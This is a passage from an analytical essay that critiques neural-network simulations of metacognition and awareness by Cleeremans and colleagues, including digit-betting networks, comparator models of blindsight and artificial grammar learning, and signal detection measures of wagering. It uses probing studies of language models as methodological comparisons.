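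Other differences make reconstruction easier. Five of the 35 targets are the second-order network's own inputs. Ten more are the first-order network's outputs, which depend on those same five activities through a single layer of weights. To reproduce these outputs, the second-order network has to learn what the first-order network does with its hidden activities, but not which answer is correct, so even a bad digit recogniser's outputs can be easy to reproduce. These differences don't all favour the same network, and nobody could correct for them from where the curves cross alone.

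Another problem is that the second-order network's targets keep changing while the first-order network learns. Its error could therefore fall simply because the targets have stopped changing, even if the hidden patterns carry no more information than before. They may have carried enough from the start, since ten different digits sent through random weights will almost always produce ten different hidden patterns. Cleeremans and colleagues don't report the obvious comparison, which would be to freeze an untrained first-order network and train a second-order network on it. If the second network reconstructed the digit shapes just as well, the first network's learning would not be what made its states readable.

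### Betting on digits

The betting simulation is the better known of the two, and Cleeremans described it again in 2011 and 2014. It uses post-decision wagering, which Persaud, McLeod and Cowey had just proposed as a measure of awareness. In this method, people bet high or low on an answer they have just given. The idea is that they will bet high when they know why they are right and low when they think they are guessing. An advantageous wager is a high bet on a right answer or a low bet on a wrong one.

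This time the first-order network had seven input units, like the seven segments of a digit on a digital watch, with 100 hidden units and ten output units. Its hidden units fed another 100 hidden units in the second-order network, and those fed two betting units. The program trained one betting unit to switch on when the first-order network was right and the other to switch on when it was wrong. The more active of the two counted as the bet. The bets carried no stakes, and Cleeremans acknowledged in 2011 that this kind of betting hardly differs from stating one's confidence.

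Both networks learned at the same time, so the second-order network was learning from material that kept changing, as Cleeremans pointed out in 2014. From one epoch to the next, the first network's hidden pattern for a 7 changed, and its answer may have gone from wrong to right.

The first-order network had a learning rate of 0.15 and a momentum of 0.5. The second-order network had two conditions, which differed only in its learning rate. Cleeremans and colleagues called a rate of 0.1 "high awareness" and a rate of 0.0000001 "low awareness". Cleeremans later conceded that this was a very crude way to represent degrees of awareness. It is crude because a learning rate only determines how quickly the weights change, and both second-order networks receive the same information about the first.

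The results are averages over ten networks and 200 epochs. The first-order network improved steadily until it named every digit correctly. The betting did something stranger. Its error rose for the first 40 epochs in both conditions and only then began to fall. In the high-awareness condition, the share of advantageous wagers started high, sank to 50% at around epoch 40 and then climbed again. The low-awareness networks showed a weaker version of the same U-shape. (The 2007 paper also says in its discussion that the observing network starts out poorly in both simulations, which is wrong for this one. Cleeremans's later descriptions have it starting well.)

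Cleeremans and colleagues explain the curve by a change in betting strategy. Early on, nearly all the first-order network's answers are wrong, so the second-order network learns to bet low every time, which is the rational choice. This strategy becomes less effective as the answers improve. At epoch 40, when half the answers are right, the second-order network reaches its "most doubtful moment". They suggest that it then stops always betting low and starts learning to use the hidden patterns to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the later papers, Cleeremans compares the system at epoch 40 to a person who answers better than chance while claiming to guess. He takes the rise that follows to reflect a shift from unconscious to conscious processing.

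The low-awareness result is puzzling because the weights into the betting units apparently could hardly change. Two hundred epochs of ten digits allow 2,000 changes to each weight. If the betting units are the S-shaped units described earlier, their error signals can't exceed about 0.15, so each weight into a betting unit could move by at most 2,000 × 0.0000001 × 0.15, or 0.00003, in total. A hundred such weights could change the unit's total input by 0.003 and its activity by less than 0.001. Momentum and changes in the layer below would add little. The network could therefore learn to switch from low bets to high ones only if its two betting units started almost exactly tied. Otherwise the U-shape in this condition must have another cause, perhaps the changing hidden activities the network receives.

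### What a constant bet earns

A much simpler strategy produces the same curve. Suppose the first-order network is right with probability p, and that someone bets high with probability h, whether or not the particular answer is right. The proportion of advantageous wagers is then

ph + (1 − p)(1 − h) = (1 − p) + h(2p − 1)

If p is below 0.5, the term 2p − 1 is negative, so the best choice is h = 0, always betting low, and the score is 1 − p. If p is above 0.5, the best choice is h = 1, always betting high, and the score is p. So a constant bettor who always makes the better of the two bets scores

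max(p, 1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.5.

| Proportion of right answers (p) | Always low | Always high | Better constant bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Someone who bets on rain every day of the wet season and on sunshine every day of the dry season will win most of their bets without ever looking at the sky. In the weeks when the seasons change and it rains on about half the days, they will win only about half.

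As the first-order network goes from about 10% right to 100%, the accuracy of the better constant bet falls from 90% to 50%, then rises to 100%. The low point comes when half the answers are right, with low bets before it and high bets after it. Cleeremans and colleagues report this pattern. The peak in the error also follows if the betting units can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If p is the proportion of right answers, squared error is lowest when the high-bet unit's activity is p and the low-bet unit's is 1 − p. The average squared error for each unit is then p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when p is 0.1, 0.25 when p is 0.5, and 0.09 again when p is 0.9.

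Switching bets at the right time doesn't require any access to hidden units either. A program could keep a single number b and update it after every answer,

b ← b + η(c − b)

where c is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and η is a small constant. This makes b a running average of recent success, and the program bets high whenever b is above 0.5. The second-order network gets the same feedback during training, so it could do much the same by gradually raising the activity of one betting unit and lowering that of the other for all hidden patterns alike. With a small η the program would switch slightly late, and its score would dip below 50% for a while.

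So the U-shape is what we would see if the second-order network tracked only how well the first was doing overall. It could also be tracking more than that, and epoch 40 is the best place to look. Let h₁ be the proportion of right answers on which it bets high, and h₂ the proportion of wrong answers on which it does so. When half the answers are right, the proportion of advantageous wagers is

½ + ½(h₁ − h₂)

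A network that could tell every right answer from every wrong one would score 100% at this point. The reported score is about 50%, which makes h₁ and h₂ equal, so high bets were no more common on right answers than on wrong ones. This isn't quite conclusive, because the curve averages ten networks, which probably didn't all reach 50% in the same epoch, and a few good bets on single answers could offset the loss in score from switching late. But the simulation gives no sign that the second network reads single states at the point where this would be easiest to see.

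The baseline also makes the comparison with unconscious knowledge look weaker. Naming one of ten digits at random is right 10% of the time, while betting at random is advantageous 50% of the time. Any system that improves from 10% to 100% accuracy must pass through a stage where half its answers are right. At that stage, naming is well above chance, but always placing the same bet does exactly as well as chance. The "dissociation" between performance and awareness must therefore appear even if the bets depend only on the overall success rate.

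The same applies to the supposed shift towards consciousness after epoch 40, which Cleeremans describes as a change from no relationship between the two networks' performance to a correlation. A constant bettor's score is 1 − p before the low point, a mirror image of the first-order network's performance, and p afterwards, the same as that performance. If the second-order network had learned to pick out individual errors, its curve should have risen clearly above the first-order network's curve in this period, but Cleeremans describes the two as rising in parallel. By the end of training, which should be the most conscious stage on his reading, there are no errors left to pick out, so always betting high is perfect and the bets carry no information about individual answers.

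### How to tell tracking from reading

The simplest control would be a second-order network trained in the same way but disconnected from the first-order hidden units, so that it received a constant input. It could still learn the overall success rate from feedback. If the intact network did better, the difference would have to come from the hidden activities.

One could also stop training the first-order network when half its answers were right, and only then train the second-order network to bet. Always making the same bet would score 50%, so a higher score would require information about individual answers.

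Even this wouldn't be enough with ten fixed digits. Suppose the frozen network always gets 0, 1, 4, 7 and 8 right and the others wrong. A second-order network could learn to recognise each digit from its hidden pattern and remember which bet goes with it. It would bet perfectly by memorising ten facts, but might fail on a smudged 7.

Researchers who study larger networks have met this problem with probes, small networks trained to read some property from another network's hidden activities. The second-order network here is in effect a probe for correctness. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave probes a second task in which each type of word had an arbitrary label, so a probe could succeed only through its own learning. We learn something about the network being read from a probe that does well on the real task and badly on the arbitrary one.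 The gap between the two scores is called the probe's selectivity. An equivalent test in the digit simulation would label five digits "right" and five "wrong" at random, then check whether the second-order network learned to bet on those labels just as easily. With 100 hidden units and ten patterns, it quite possibly would learn them as easily.

Testing the probe on items left out of its training is another protection. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which uses probes to study how language models count characters, relies partly on this in arguing that it doesn't need control tasks. The digit simulation lacks this protection because it uses the same ten patterns for training and for measuring the bets. Adding random noise to the digits would provide new items and let the first-order network get some 7s right and others wrong.

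*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) provides the closest parallel to the constant bettor. It uses probes to predict whether a hidden state taken from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when inserted elsewhere. States from early positions in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. The paper therefore compares the probes with control probes that can succeed only by predicting the success rate of each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The betting simulation needs the same control, with epochs in place of positions. The program would shuffle the labels "right" and "wrong" among the ten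 digits separately in each epoch, which would keep the epoch's success rate but break the link between the labels and particular hidden patterns. A network trained on the shuffled labels could learn only the success rate, and the network trained on the real labels would have to beat it.

The same problem affects experiments on people. Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, reanalysed published data and compared tasks of a single difficulty with tasks whose difficulty the program kept adjusting. Varying the difficulty inflated a wide range of measures of how well people judged their own answers. *Measuring metacognitive performance* explains that it is easier to be confident when right and doubtful when wrong if some trials are objectively easier than others.

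Training makes this effect extreme. If a constant bettor bets low on 100 answers from a point in training when 10% are right, and high on 100 from a point when 90% are right, then 90 of the 100 right answers get a high bet and 90 of the 100 wrong ones get a low bet. Pooled, these bets look like excellent self-knowledge, even though the bettor couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones within either set. Cleeremans and colleagues do plot each epoch separately, but their account of a network that first doubts and then knows depends on comparing epochs.

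### What the authors claim for it

Cleeremans and colleagues called the simulations preliminary and claimed only "a limited form of metarepresentation", meaning that the second-order network's hidden activities re-represent the first-order network's states. (Whether re-coding a state is enough to represent it is a further question.) They denied that any artificial system of the time could meet their conditions for consciousness. They were bolder about learning, and thought the simulations captured how expertise develops from implicit to explicit knowledge. However, the third stage in their account, where a skill becomes automatic, doesn't occur in either simulation.

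In 2007 they described the second-order network as entirely independent of the first network's causal chain. By 2011 Cleeremans counted the betting network among the simulations that lack this independence. The second-order network has no effect on how the digit is named, but it depends on the hidden units that produce that name.

The group later saw this dependence as a serious limitation. *Metacognitive Networks and Measures of Consciousness* (Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans, 2009) discusses a card-game simulation in which the second-order network again reads hidden units. Cleeremans later said that it works in the same way as the digit simulation. The paper accepts that such a network improves its bets by trial and error, and that a person could learn to do this unconsciously. *Know thyself* (Pasquali et al., 2010) goes further and says that such a network doesn't represent accuracy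 at all, so its knowledge can't become attitude-explicit and remains "in" the system. By this later standard, the digit network never knew that it knew. The group also worried that a second-order network might learn only to match particular patterns with particular bets, and for some of their later betting networks they replaced the hidden activities with a direct comparison of the first-order network's input and output.

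## Networks that bet on their own answers

The networks that use this comparison appear in *Know thyself*, where Pasquali and colleagues tried to reproduce the results of three experiments on people. Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey published the experiments in 2007, and wanted to show that people can make good decisions without being aware that they are good. Each experiment used post-decision wagering, in which people bet on a decision they had just made and won the amount they bet if they were right or lost it if they were wrong.

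### The experiments on people

Persaud (2009), in *Post-decision wagering*, gives two reasons for using bets instead of asking people how sure they are. People may not bother to report their confidence accurately unless they gain something by it. They also understand words like "aware" and "confident" differently, so one person's 8 out of 10 may be another's 6. Betting needs so little explanation that it works with small children. Persaud describes a study by Ted Ruffman and colleagues in which three-year-olds predicted where a character in a story would go, then bet counters they could later exchange for stickers. The children tended to bet high on wrong predictions, even while looking at the right place.

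GY, the blindsight patient in the first experiment, had lost part of his sight after a car accident. In one task he had to say whether a faint grating was present. According to Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness*, he was right 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but he bet high on only 48% of his right answers. That last figure needs some caution, because *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* shows that changing the size of the bets alone can shift it. In another task he had to say where a stimulus was. He was right 74% of the time with faint stimuli and rarely bet high, and right 90% of the time with clear ones and usually bet high.

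In the artificial grammar experiment, people memorised strings of letters such as XMTVR, then judged whether new strings followed the same hidden rules and bet on their answers. They were right 81% of the time, but bet high on only 45% of their right answers, compared with 32% of their wrong ones. When the experimenters later explained the rules, the bets improved. Knowing the rules should also make the strings easier to judge, which might by itself have improved the bets, so the experimenters showed each string more briefly to keep accuracy down.

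The third experiment used the Iowa gambling task, in which people repeatedly take a card from one of four decks. Two decks make money in the long run and two lose it, but some losing cards are in decks that also offer large rewards. Persaud's group asked people to bet on each card before turning it over. The bets were $20 or $40, according to a news report in Scientific American. People learned to favour the good decks, but they usually took at least 30 cards from them before they began to bet high.

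Researchers had disagreed about what people know at this stage. Antoine Bechara and colleagues asked open questions and concluded that people make good choices before they know why. Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked specific questions, such as how much someone would expect to win on average from ten cards of deck 1, and concluded that people do know. When Persaud's group added specific questions at every tenth card, people's choices did not improve, but the delay in their betting disappeared. Persaud proposed that questions can change the awareness they are supposed to measure.

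### The comparator

To reproduce the blindsight and grammar experiments, Pasquali and colleagues used an autoassociator as the first-order network. The second-order network compared its output with its input, unit by unit. Its hidden layer was a comparator, in which each unit received the activity xᵢ of one input unit and the activity oᵢ of the matching output unit, and computed the difference:

dᵢ = xᵢ − oᵢ

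Two betting units, one for high bets and one for low, each took a weighted sum of these differences, and the more active unit determined the bet. The weights into the comparator were fixed. Training adjusted only the weights from the comparator to the betting units, so that the network would bet high when the first-order answer was right and low when it was wrong. This network held the error as a pattern of activity that other units could take as input, whereas in the digit recogniser described earlier the error existed only in the training program.

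In an invented example, four units stand for four places where a light might appear, and the light is in the third. The most active output unit counts as the network's answer. Every weight into the high-bet unit is −2, and every weight into the low-bet unit is 2.

| | Input | Output | Differences | Sum | Bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear input, right answer | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | −0.1, −0.1, 0.2, −0.1 | −0.1 | High |
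| Noisy input, right answer | 0.3, 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.7 | Low |
| Noisy input, wrong answer | 0.4, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.7 | Low |

With the clear input, the high-bet unit has a total input of 0.2 and an activity of 0.55, while the low-bet unit's activity is 0.45. With either noisy input, the high-bet unit's total input is −1.4, which gives it an activity of 0.20, and the low-bet unit's activity is 0.80.

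When the network removes the noise from its input and finds the light, it still bets low because its clean output differs from the noisy input. The comparator measures how closely the output matches the input, which is often, but not always, a good guide to whether the answer is right.

The signs of the differences cause another difficulty. Suppose the network confuses the first and third places. If it puts a light from the third place in the first, the differences might be (−0.9, 0, 0.9, 0). If it puts a light from the first place in the third, they would be (0.9, 0, −0.9, 0). These errors are equally large, so the network should bet low on both. But the high-bet unit's total input minus the low-bet unit's has the form

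s = b + Σᵢ vᵢdᵢ

where b is a constant and each vᵢ is the difference between two weights. The network bets high when s is positive. A perfect copy has differences of zero, so a high bet on it requires b to be positive. For the two opposite errors, the weighted sums are k and −k, so s is b + k for one and b − k for the other. They add up to 2b, which means they can't both be negative. So a network that bets high on a perfect copy must also bet high on at least one of the two errors, regardless of its weights.

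The comparator can still be useful if most errors go in the same direction, for example because a half-trained network's outputs are generally too weak. But the bet then depends on the typical direction of the errors, not their size. Squaring each difference before adding them would solve this. Pasquali and colleagues claim that the second-order network has "conceptually learned" to judge accuracy independently of the task, but a weighted sum of signed differences cannot guarantee that.

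They chose a comparator partly because comparators already appear in theories of action and the sense of agency, in which the brain compares what it expected with what happened. They also wanted the second-order network to get its information from outside the causal chain that produces the first-order answer, but it does so only partly, because the output it reads comes from that chain. Timmermans, Schilbach and colleagues (2012), in *Higher order thoughts in action*, accept this and call the design a hybrid between networks that get confidence from the first-order process and networks that get it by a separate route.

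### Blindsight as noise

Pasquali and colleagues trained 15 networks to locate stimuli and bet on their answers at the same time. They then tested the networks on the same patterns, with and without extra noise in the input. The patterns with extra noise represented GY's faint stimuli, and the others represented his clear ones.

They could have imitated blindsight by cutting the connections between the first-order and second-order networks, but a second-order network without information obviously can't bet well, so the result would have been uninteresting. Also, GY's damage was to the primary visual cortex, an early stage of vision, and noise in the input affects everything after it.

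The table gives percentages of all trials.

| | GY, faint stimuli | Networks, extra noise | GY, clear stimuli | Networks, no extra noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High bet, right | 12 | 29 | 72 | 50.5 |
| High bet, wrong | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Low bet, right | 62 | 49.5 | 18 | 29.5 |
| Low bet, wrong | 20 | 19.5 | 8 | 15.5 |
| **Right answers** | 74 | 78.5 | 90 | 80 |
| **Advantageous wagers** | 32 | 48.5 | 80 | 66 |

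The noise hardly affected the networks' accuracy, but advantageous wagers fell from 66% to 48.5%, about the level expected from random betting. A plausible explanation is that the noise made the networks' outputs match their inputs less closely, so the comparator's signal led them to bet low more often, even though they could still recognise most of the patterns they had learned. This comparison is better in one respect than the one in the human experiment, where GY's accuracy also differed a good deal between the two conditions.

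Pasquali and colleagues say that the simulations closely capture the experimental results. The simulations fit the general pattern better than the individual numbers. With faint stimuli, GY bet high on 18% of trials and the networks on 31%. He was also slightly more likely to bet high after a wrong answer than after a right one, while the networks were much more likely to bet high after a right one.

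The noise also has to represent both brain damage and low visibility. GY had the same brain damage in both conditions, and the experimenters changed only how visible the stimulus was, but the networks have no damage in the clear condition. Their noisy condition could equally describe a driver with normal sight trying to read a road sign in fog. The driver might guess correctly and be reluctant to bet on it, but she would still see the fog and a vague shape in it, whereas GY usually reports seeing nothing. The simulation reproduces GY's reluctance to bet but doesn't explain what is special about blindsight.

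### Betting on unfamiliar strings

Apart from the added noise, the blindsight networks had met all their test patterns before, so they may have learned which particular patterns to trust. People can do more than this. Someone at a pub quiz can have a good idea of whether her answer is right even if nobody has ever asked her the question before. Pasquali and colleagues wanted the grammar networks to bet on new material in a similar way, so they trained the betting separately:

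1. The program presented random patterns to both networks. The first-order network learned from half of them and not from the other half.
2. The second-order network learned to bet high when the first-order network's output matched its input, and low when it didn't.
3. The program reset the first-order network's weights to their starting values and froze the second-order network's weights.
4. The first-order network learned to reproduce grammatical strings, for either a short or a long time.
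5. Both networks dealt with new strings, some grammatical and some not.

The second-order network had received no information about the grammar, and its weights stayed fixed while the first-order network learned it. If the second-order network bet well, it must have been using something it learned from the random patterns. Similarly, a proofreader who has learned to compare a copy with an original can spot many mistakes in a language she doesn't speak. Pasquali and colleagues see the network's pretraining as a substitute for childhood, in which a person learns to judge their own answers in many different tasks.

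At each position, the first-order network output the letter whose unit was most active. It had learned to reproduce grammatical strings, so it should reproduce a new grammatical string fairly well and garble an ungrammatical one. Fifteen networks with short training represented people who didn't know the rules, and 15 with long training represented people who did.

| | People, rules unexplained | Networks, short training | People, rules explained | Networks, long training |
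|---|---|---|---|---|
| High bet, right | 36 | 36.5 | 53.2 | 63.5 |
| High bet, wrong | 6.5 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Low bet, right | 44.5 | 35.5 | 20.1 | 34.5 |
| Low bet, wrong | 13 | 19.5 | 19.4 | 1.5 |
| **Right answers** | 80.5 | 72 | 73.3 | 98 |
| **Advantageous wagers** | 49 | 56 | 72.6 | 65 |

People and networks performed fairly similarly without the rules, but much less so in the condition with the rules. People bet better after hearing the rules, even though a shorter viewing time made them slightly less accurate than before. The networks also bet better, but their accuracy rose from 72% to 98%. At that accuracy, always betting high would have made 98% of wagers advantageous, not 65%.

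Pasquali and colleagues knew about this difference. They didn't simulate the shorter viewing time. In their 2009 conference paper, they left the human results for this condition blank and said they would not compare the networks with them. In the 2010 paper, they filled in these results with numbers extrapolated from a graph in Persaud's supplementary material. They also describe 56% advantageous wagers as a failure to bet well and 65% as success, which is a small gap on which to base a distinction between unconscious and conscious knowledge.

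The training may explain why even the better networks placed so many low bets. When the first-order network correctly rejects an ungrammatical string, a high bet is the better choice. But the first-order network presumably rejects the string because it can't reproduce it, and the second-order network learned during pretraining to bet low when the output didn't match the input. The second-order network would then often bet low on correct rejections, and its bets would partly reflect whether a string was grammatical, as well as whether the judgement was right.

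The simulation shows that a betting rule learned on one kind of material can be useful on another, which the digit simulation from 2007 couldn't have shown. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) later used a second network in a grammar task and in agents that learn from rewards.

### The card game

An autoassociator doesn't suit the Iowa gambling task because the right answer isn't in the input, and nobody can tell from the backs of the four decks which one will win. Pasquali and colleagues therefore used a first-order network that chose a deck and then learned from whether the card won or lost. The second-order network's hidden units received the activities of the first-order hidden units and fed two betting units. This network learned to bet high when the chosen card won and low when the card lost. Both networks learned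 at the same time.

Pasquali and colleagues ran 15 networks with a low second-order learning rate and 15 with a high one, leaving the first-order network unchanged. The low-rate networks began choosing good decks well before their bets improved, like the people who were not asked questions. In the high-rate networks, the bets improved almost as early as the choices, as they did for the people who were asked questions.

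People playing this game find out after every card whether their bet was a good one, so they could improve their bets unconsciously. Pasquali and colleagues therefore consider wagering a less suitable measure of awareness here than in the other two experiments. In 2009 they argued that wagering is a subjective measure in some experiments and an objective one in others, depending on how the person arrives at the bet. On this view, a high bet can express self-knowledge in the grammar task but habit in the card game.

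They attribute the card network's failure to represent its own accuracy to its causal dependence on the first-order network. This is a strange reason, since a fuel gauge can represent the amount of fuel in a tank only because the fuel affects its reading, and the comparator in the grammar simulation also depends on the first-order network. A better reason is that the card network's skill is narrow. It has learned which bets go with hidden patterns that arise in one game, so its bets would probably become useless if the program reset the first-order network, whereas the comparator remains usable after such a reset.

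According to Cleeremans's theory, a brain learns its metarepresentations, but the modellers wired the comparator by hand. In 2009 they called its metarepresentations innate, and the networks learn only how to use them. Pasquali and colleagues suggest that a brain might begin with narrow betting systems like the one in the card game and, after using them in many tasks with feedback, gradually develop a general comparator. None of the three simulations includes this development, which is the part most important to the theory.

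### What the modellers changed

In all three simulations, the modellers created the contrast between low and high awareness by changing one setting.

| Experiment | What differed for people | What differed for the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Blindsight | How visible the stimulus was | The amount of noise in the input |
| Artificial grammar | Whether they knew the rules, with shorter viewing times if they did | How long the first-order network trained |
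| Iowa gambling task | Whether they answered questions about their strategy | How fast the second-order network learned |

These choices affect how much we can learn from a match with the human results. In the blindsight simulation, the noise could have reduced accuracy as much as it reduced good betting. In the grammar simulation, it wasn't obvious in advance that a frozen second-order network would bet better just because the first-order network had learned more. But longer practice is a poor stand-in for an explanation, because an explanation can change what someone knows in a minute.

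The card simulation gives the least new information. The modellers made one second-order network learn faster than the other, and its bets improved sooner. This fits the idea that the questions helped people learn about their own choices, but it doesn't explain how answering a question every ten cards could have that effect. As in the digit simulation, the faster network may have tracked only how often the first-order network succeeded.

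### Testing after every block

Timmermans and colleagues later reran the grammar and blindsight simulations, testing the networks after every block of training instead of only at the end of each condition. In the original grammar simulation, the short training had lasted three blocks and the long training had lasted twelve.

They analysed the results with signal detection theory, which separates how well a system distinguishes two things from how readily it gives one of the two answers. A smoke alarm is sensitive if it can distinguish smoke from steam. Its criterion is how strong the signal must be before it goes off. An alarm with a conservative criterion seldom goes off, even if it is sensitive. For bets, type 2 sensitivity is how well high and low bets separate right answers from wrong ones, and a conservative bettor seldom bets high.

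In the grammar simulation, type 1 sensitivity rose steadily from zero as the first-order network learned. Type 2 sensitivity also rose, by a smaller amount, even though the second-order network's weights never changed. The first-order network must therefore have become easier to judge as it learned. This supports Cleeremans's claim that learning improves the quality of representations. But the second-order network didn't learn, so the rise in type 2 sensitivity doesn't come from learning about oneself.

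More surprisingly, the blindsight networks' type 2 sensitivity had already peaked by the time they began to locate the stimuli, after about 30 blocks. At that point they also bet high very readily. As their type 1 performance improved over the remaining 120 blocks, their type 2 sensitivity fell to a more moderate level and they bet more cautiously. Timmermans and colleagues conclude that a second-order network can build useful knowledge about a first-order network that performs poorly.

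Another possible explanation is that the second-order network bets well by detecting the stimulus itself, since the comparator also receives the input. Suppose that an almost untrained first-order network always responds as if no stimulus were there. It is then right on every empty trial and wrong on all the others, so detecting the stimulus is enough to bet very well. The second-order network's type 2 sensitivity would be excellent, but only because it used information about the stimulus that the first-order network failed to use. To rule this out, the modellers would have to check whether the bets still separated right answers from wrong ones within the trials with a stimulus, or within those without one.

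When Timmermans and colleagues added noise to the trained blindsight networks, the networks kept some type 2 sensitivity, meaning that they could still distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones to some extent, but they seldom bet high. Persaud's results for GY suggest instead that GY had lost the sensitivity itself. Timmermans and colleagues cite work by Morten Overgaard and colleagues, who found that patients with blindsight keep some sensitivity when they can describe their experience on a finer scale than "high" or "low". If that is right, the networks resemble the patients even though they don't match Persaud's data, which the group built them to reproduce.

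Timmermans and colleagues also name two limitations. Their networks compute each answer in a single step, while people take time to decide, and the second-order network can't influence the first. Someone who doubts her answer can look again, but a low bet in these simulations doesn't change the answer. The group imagines a first-order network with six or seven hidden layers. A second-order network could predict its final answer from the early layers and correct it before the first-order network had finished. This design would be closer to the inner loop of Cleeremans's theory.

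## What the bets measure

Timmermans and colleagues could separate sensitivity from caution because they applied signal detection theory to the bets. Pasquali and colleagues had relied mainly on the share of advantageous wagers, which depends on both, and also on how often the answers are right. If p is the proportion of right answers, H the proportion of right answers that get a high bet, and F the proportion of wrong answers that get one, the share is

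A = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

Suppose Mia and Tom each get 80 out of 100 quiz questions right. Mia bets high on 40 of her right answers and 2 of her wrong ones, while Tom bets high every time. Mia makes 40 advantageous high bets and 18 advantageous low ones, so 58% of her bets are advantageous. Tom's share is 80%, although his bets carry no information about which of his answers are right. On a harder quiz, Mia gets 50 questions right but still bets high on half of her right answers (H = 0.5) and a tenth of her wrong ones (F = 0.1). Her share of advantageous bets rises to 70%, even though she judges her answers no better than before.

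### Separating the ingredients

Psychologists call H the type 2 hit rate and F the type 2 false-alarm rate. Type 2 d′ combines them into a measure of sensitivity:

type 2 d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Mia's type 2 d′ is 0 − (−1.28), or 1.28. Anyone who bets high equally often on right and wrong answers scores 0. A second formula measures caution:

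criterion = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

It is positive for people who are reluctant to bet high. Mia's criterion is 0.64.

These formulas would separate sensitivity from caution completely if people's confidence in their right and wrong answers followed normal distributions with the same spread. The philosopher Matthias Michel points out in *Confidence in consciousness research* that simulations and experiments contradict this assumption. If someone has to say whether a faint line tilts left or right, most of her mistakes will be on lines that looked nearly upright, while her right answers will include many on lines that looked clearly tilted. The two distributions therefore have different shapes, so type 2 d′ can change somewhat when a person merely becomes more cautious.

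The area under the type 2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve does not require this assumption. An experimenter asks for confidence on a scale from 1 to 6, then counts only the 6s as high, then the 5s and 6s, and so on. Each cut-off gives a value for F and H, which is one point on the curve. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for someone with no sensitivity and 1 for someone whose confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. High and low bets give only one point, so the usual estimate is (1 + H − F)/2, which is 0.7 for Mia. That estimate still changes with caution, which is a good reason to ask for more than two levels of confidence.

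Both measures also rise when the task gets easier. A birdwatcher will usually separate her right identifications from her wrong ones better at noon than at dusk, even if she makes equally good use of what she sees. Psychologists introduced meta-d′ to deal with this. It is the type 1 sensitivity that an ideal judge, whose confidence depends on how far the evidence lies from the borderline between two answers, would need to produce the person's pattern of confidence. Dividing meta-d′ by the person's actual type 1 d′ gives the M-ratio. A ratio of 1 means that she used all the evidence behind her answers when she judged them, and a lower ratio means that some of it was lost. The ratio can exceed 1, for instance if she keeps taking in evidence after answering.

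### The blindsight networks were cautious

The next table is new arithmetic on the pooled percentages that Pasquali and colleagues published for their blindsight and grammar simulations.

| Condition | Hit rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | Type 2 d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GY, faint stimuli | 16.2 | 23.1 | −0.25 | 0.86 |
| GY, clear stimuli | 80.0 | 20.0 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Networks, extra noise | 36.9 | 9.3 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
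| Networks, no extra noise | 63.1 | 22.5 | 1.09 | 0.21 |
| People, rules unexplained | 44.7 | 33.3 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| People, rules explained | 72.6 | 27.3 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| Networks, short training | 50.7 | 30.4 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Networks, long training | 64.8 | 25.0 | 1.05 | 0.15 |

With extra noise, the networks were right 94% of the time when they bet high and 72% of the time when they bet low. Their bets therefore picked out their right answers fairly well, although Pasquali and colleagues say that these networks bet "at chance level". GY's bets on faint stimuli didn't pick out his right answers at all, since he was right 67% of the time when he bet high and 76% of the time when he bet low.

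Extra noise mainly made the networks more cautious and barely changed their sensitivity, which fell from 1.09 to 0.99. At that lower sensitivity, if the noisy networks had bet as readily as the others, about 64% of their wagers would have been advantageous, close to the others' 66%. Almost all of the drop to 48.5% therefore comes from a reluctance to bet high. GY also became more cautious, but the simulation doesn't reproduce his loss of the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the later rerun by Timmermans and colleagues, noisy networks kept some sensitivity but rarely bet high, which confirmed the pattern in the 2010 figures.

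This matters for the claim about awareness because Pasquali and colleagues infer unconscious knowledge when people perform above chance and their wagers are independent of their performance, which psychologists call the zero-correlation criterion. GY's bets on faint stimuli meet it, but the noisy networks' bets don't. A related test, the guessing criterion, is whether people still do better than chance on the answers they call guesses. The networks were right on 72% of the answers they bet low on, so they might well pass this test, but so could a cautious bettor with excellent self-knowledge.

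The ideal judge offers another comparison. Nobody can calculate meta-d′ from these tables, because they don't show how the bets were divided among the different kinds of right and wrong answers. A rough benchmark is possible, however, if we treat each task as an unbiased choice between two equally likely answers, with equal, normally distributed noise. Type 1 d′ is then 2z(p). If the judge is right and bets high on a proportion r of all trials, the proportion w on which the judge is wrong and bets high follows from

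z(w) = z(r) − 2z(p)

For the noisy networks, p is 0.785 and r is 0.29, which makes w about 0.017. An ideal judge would therefore bet high on 8% of the wrong answers, and the networks did so on 9%. On this benchmark, their bets were almost as good as their accuracy allowed. An ideal judge with GY's results for faint stimuli would have bet high on 3% of the wrong answers, but GY did so on 23%.

### The grammar networks improved unevenly

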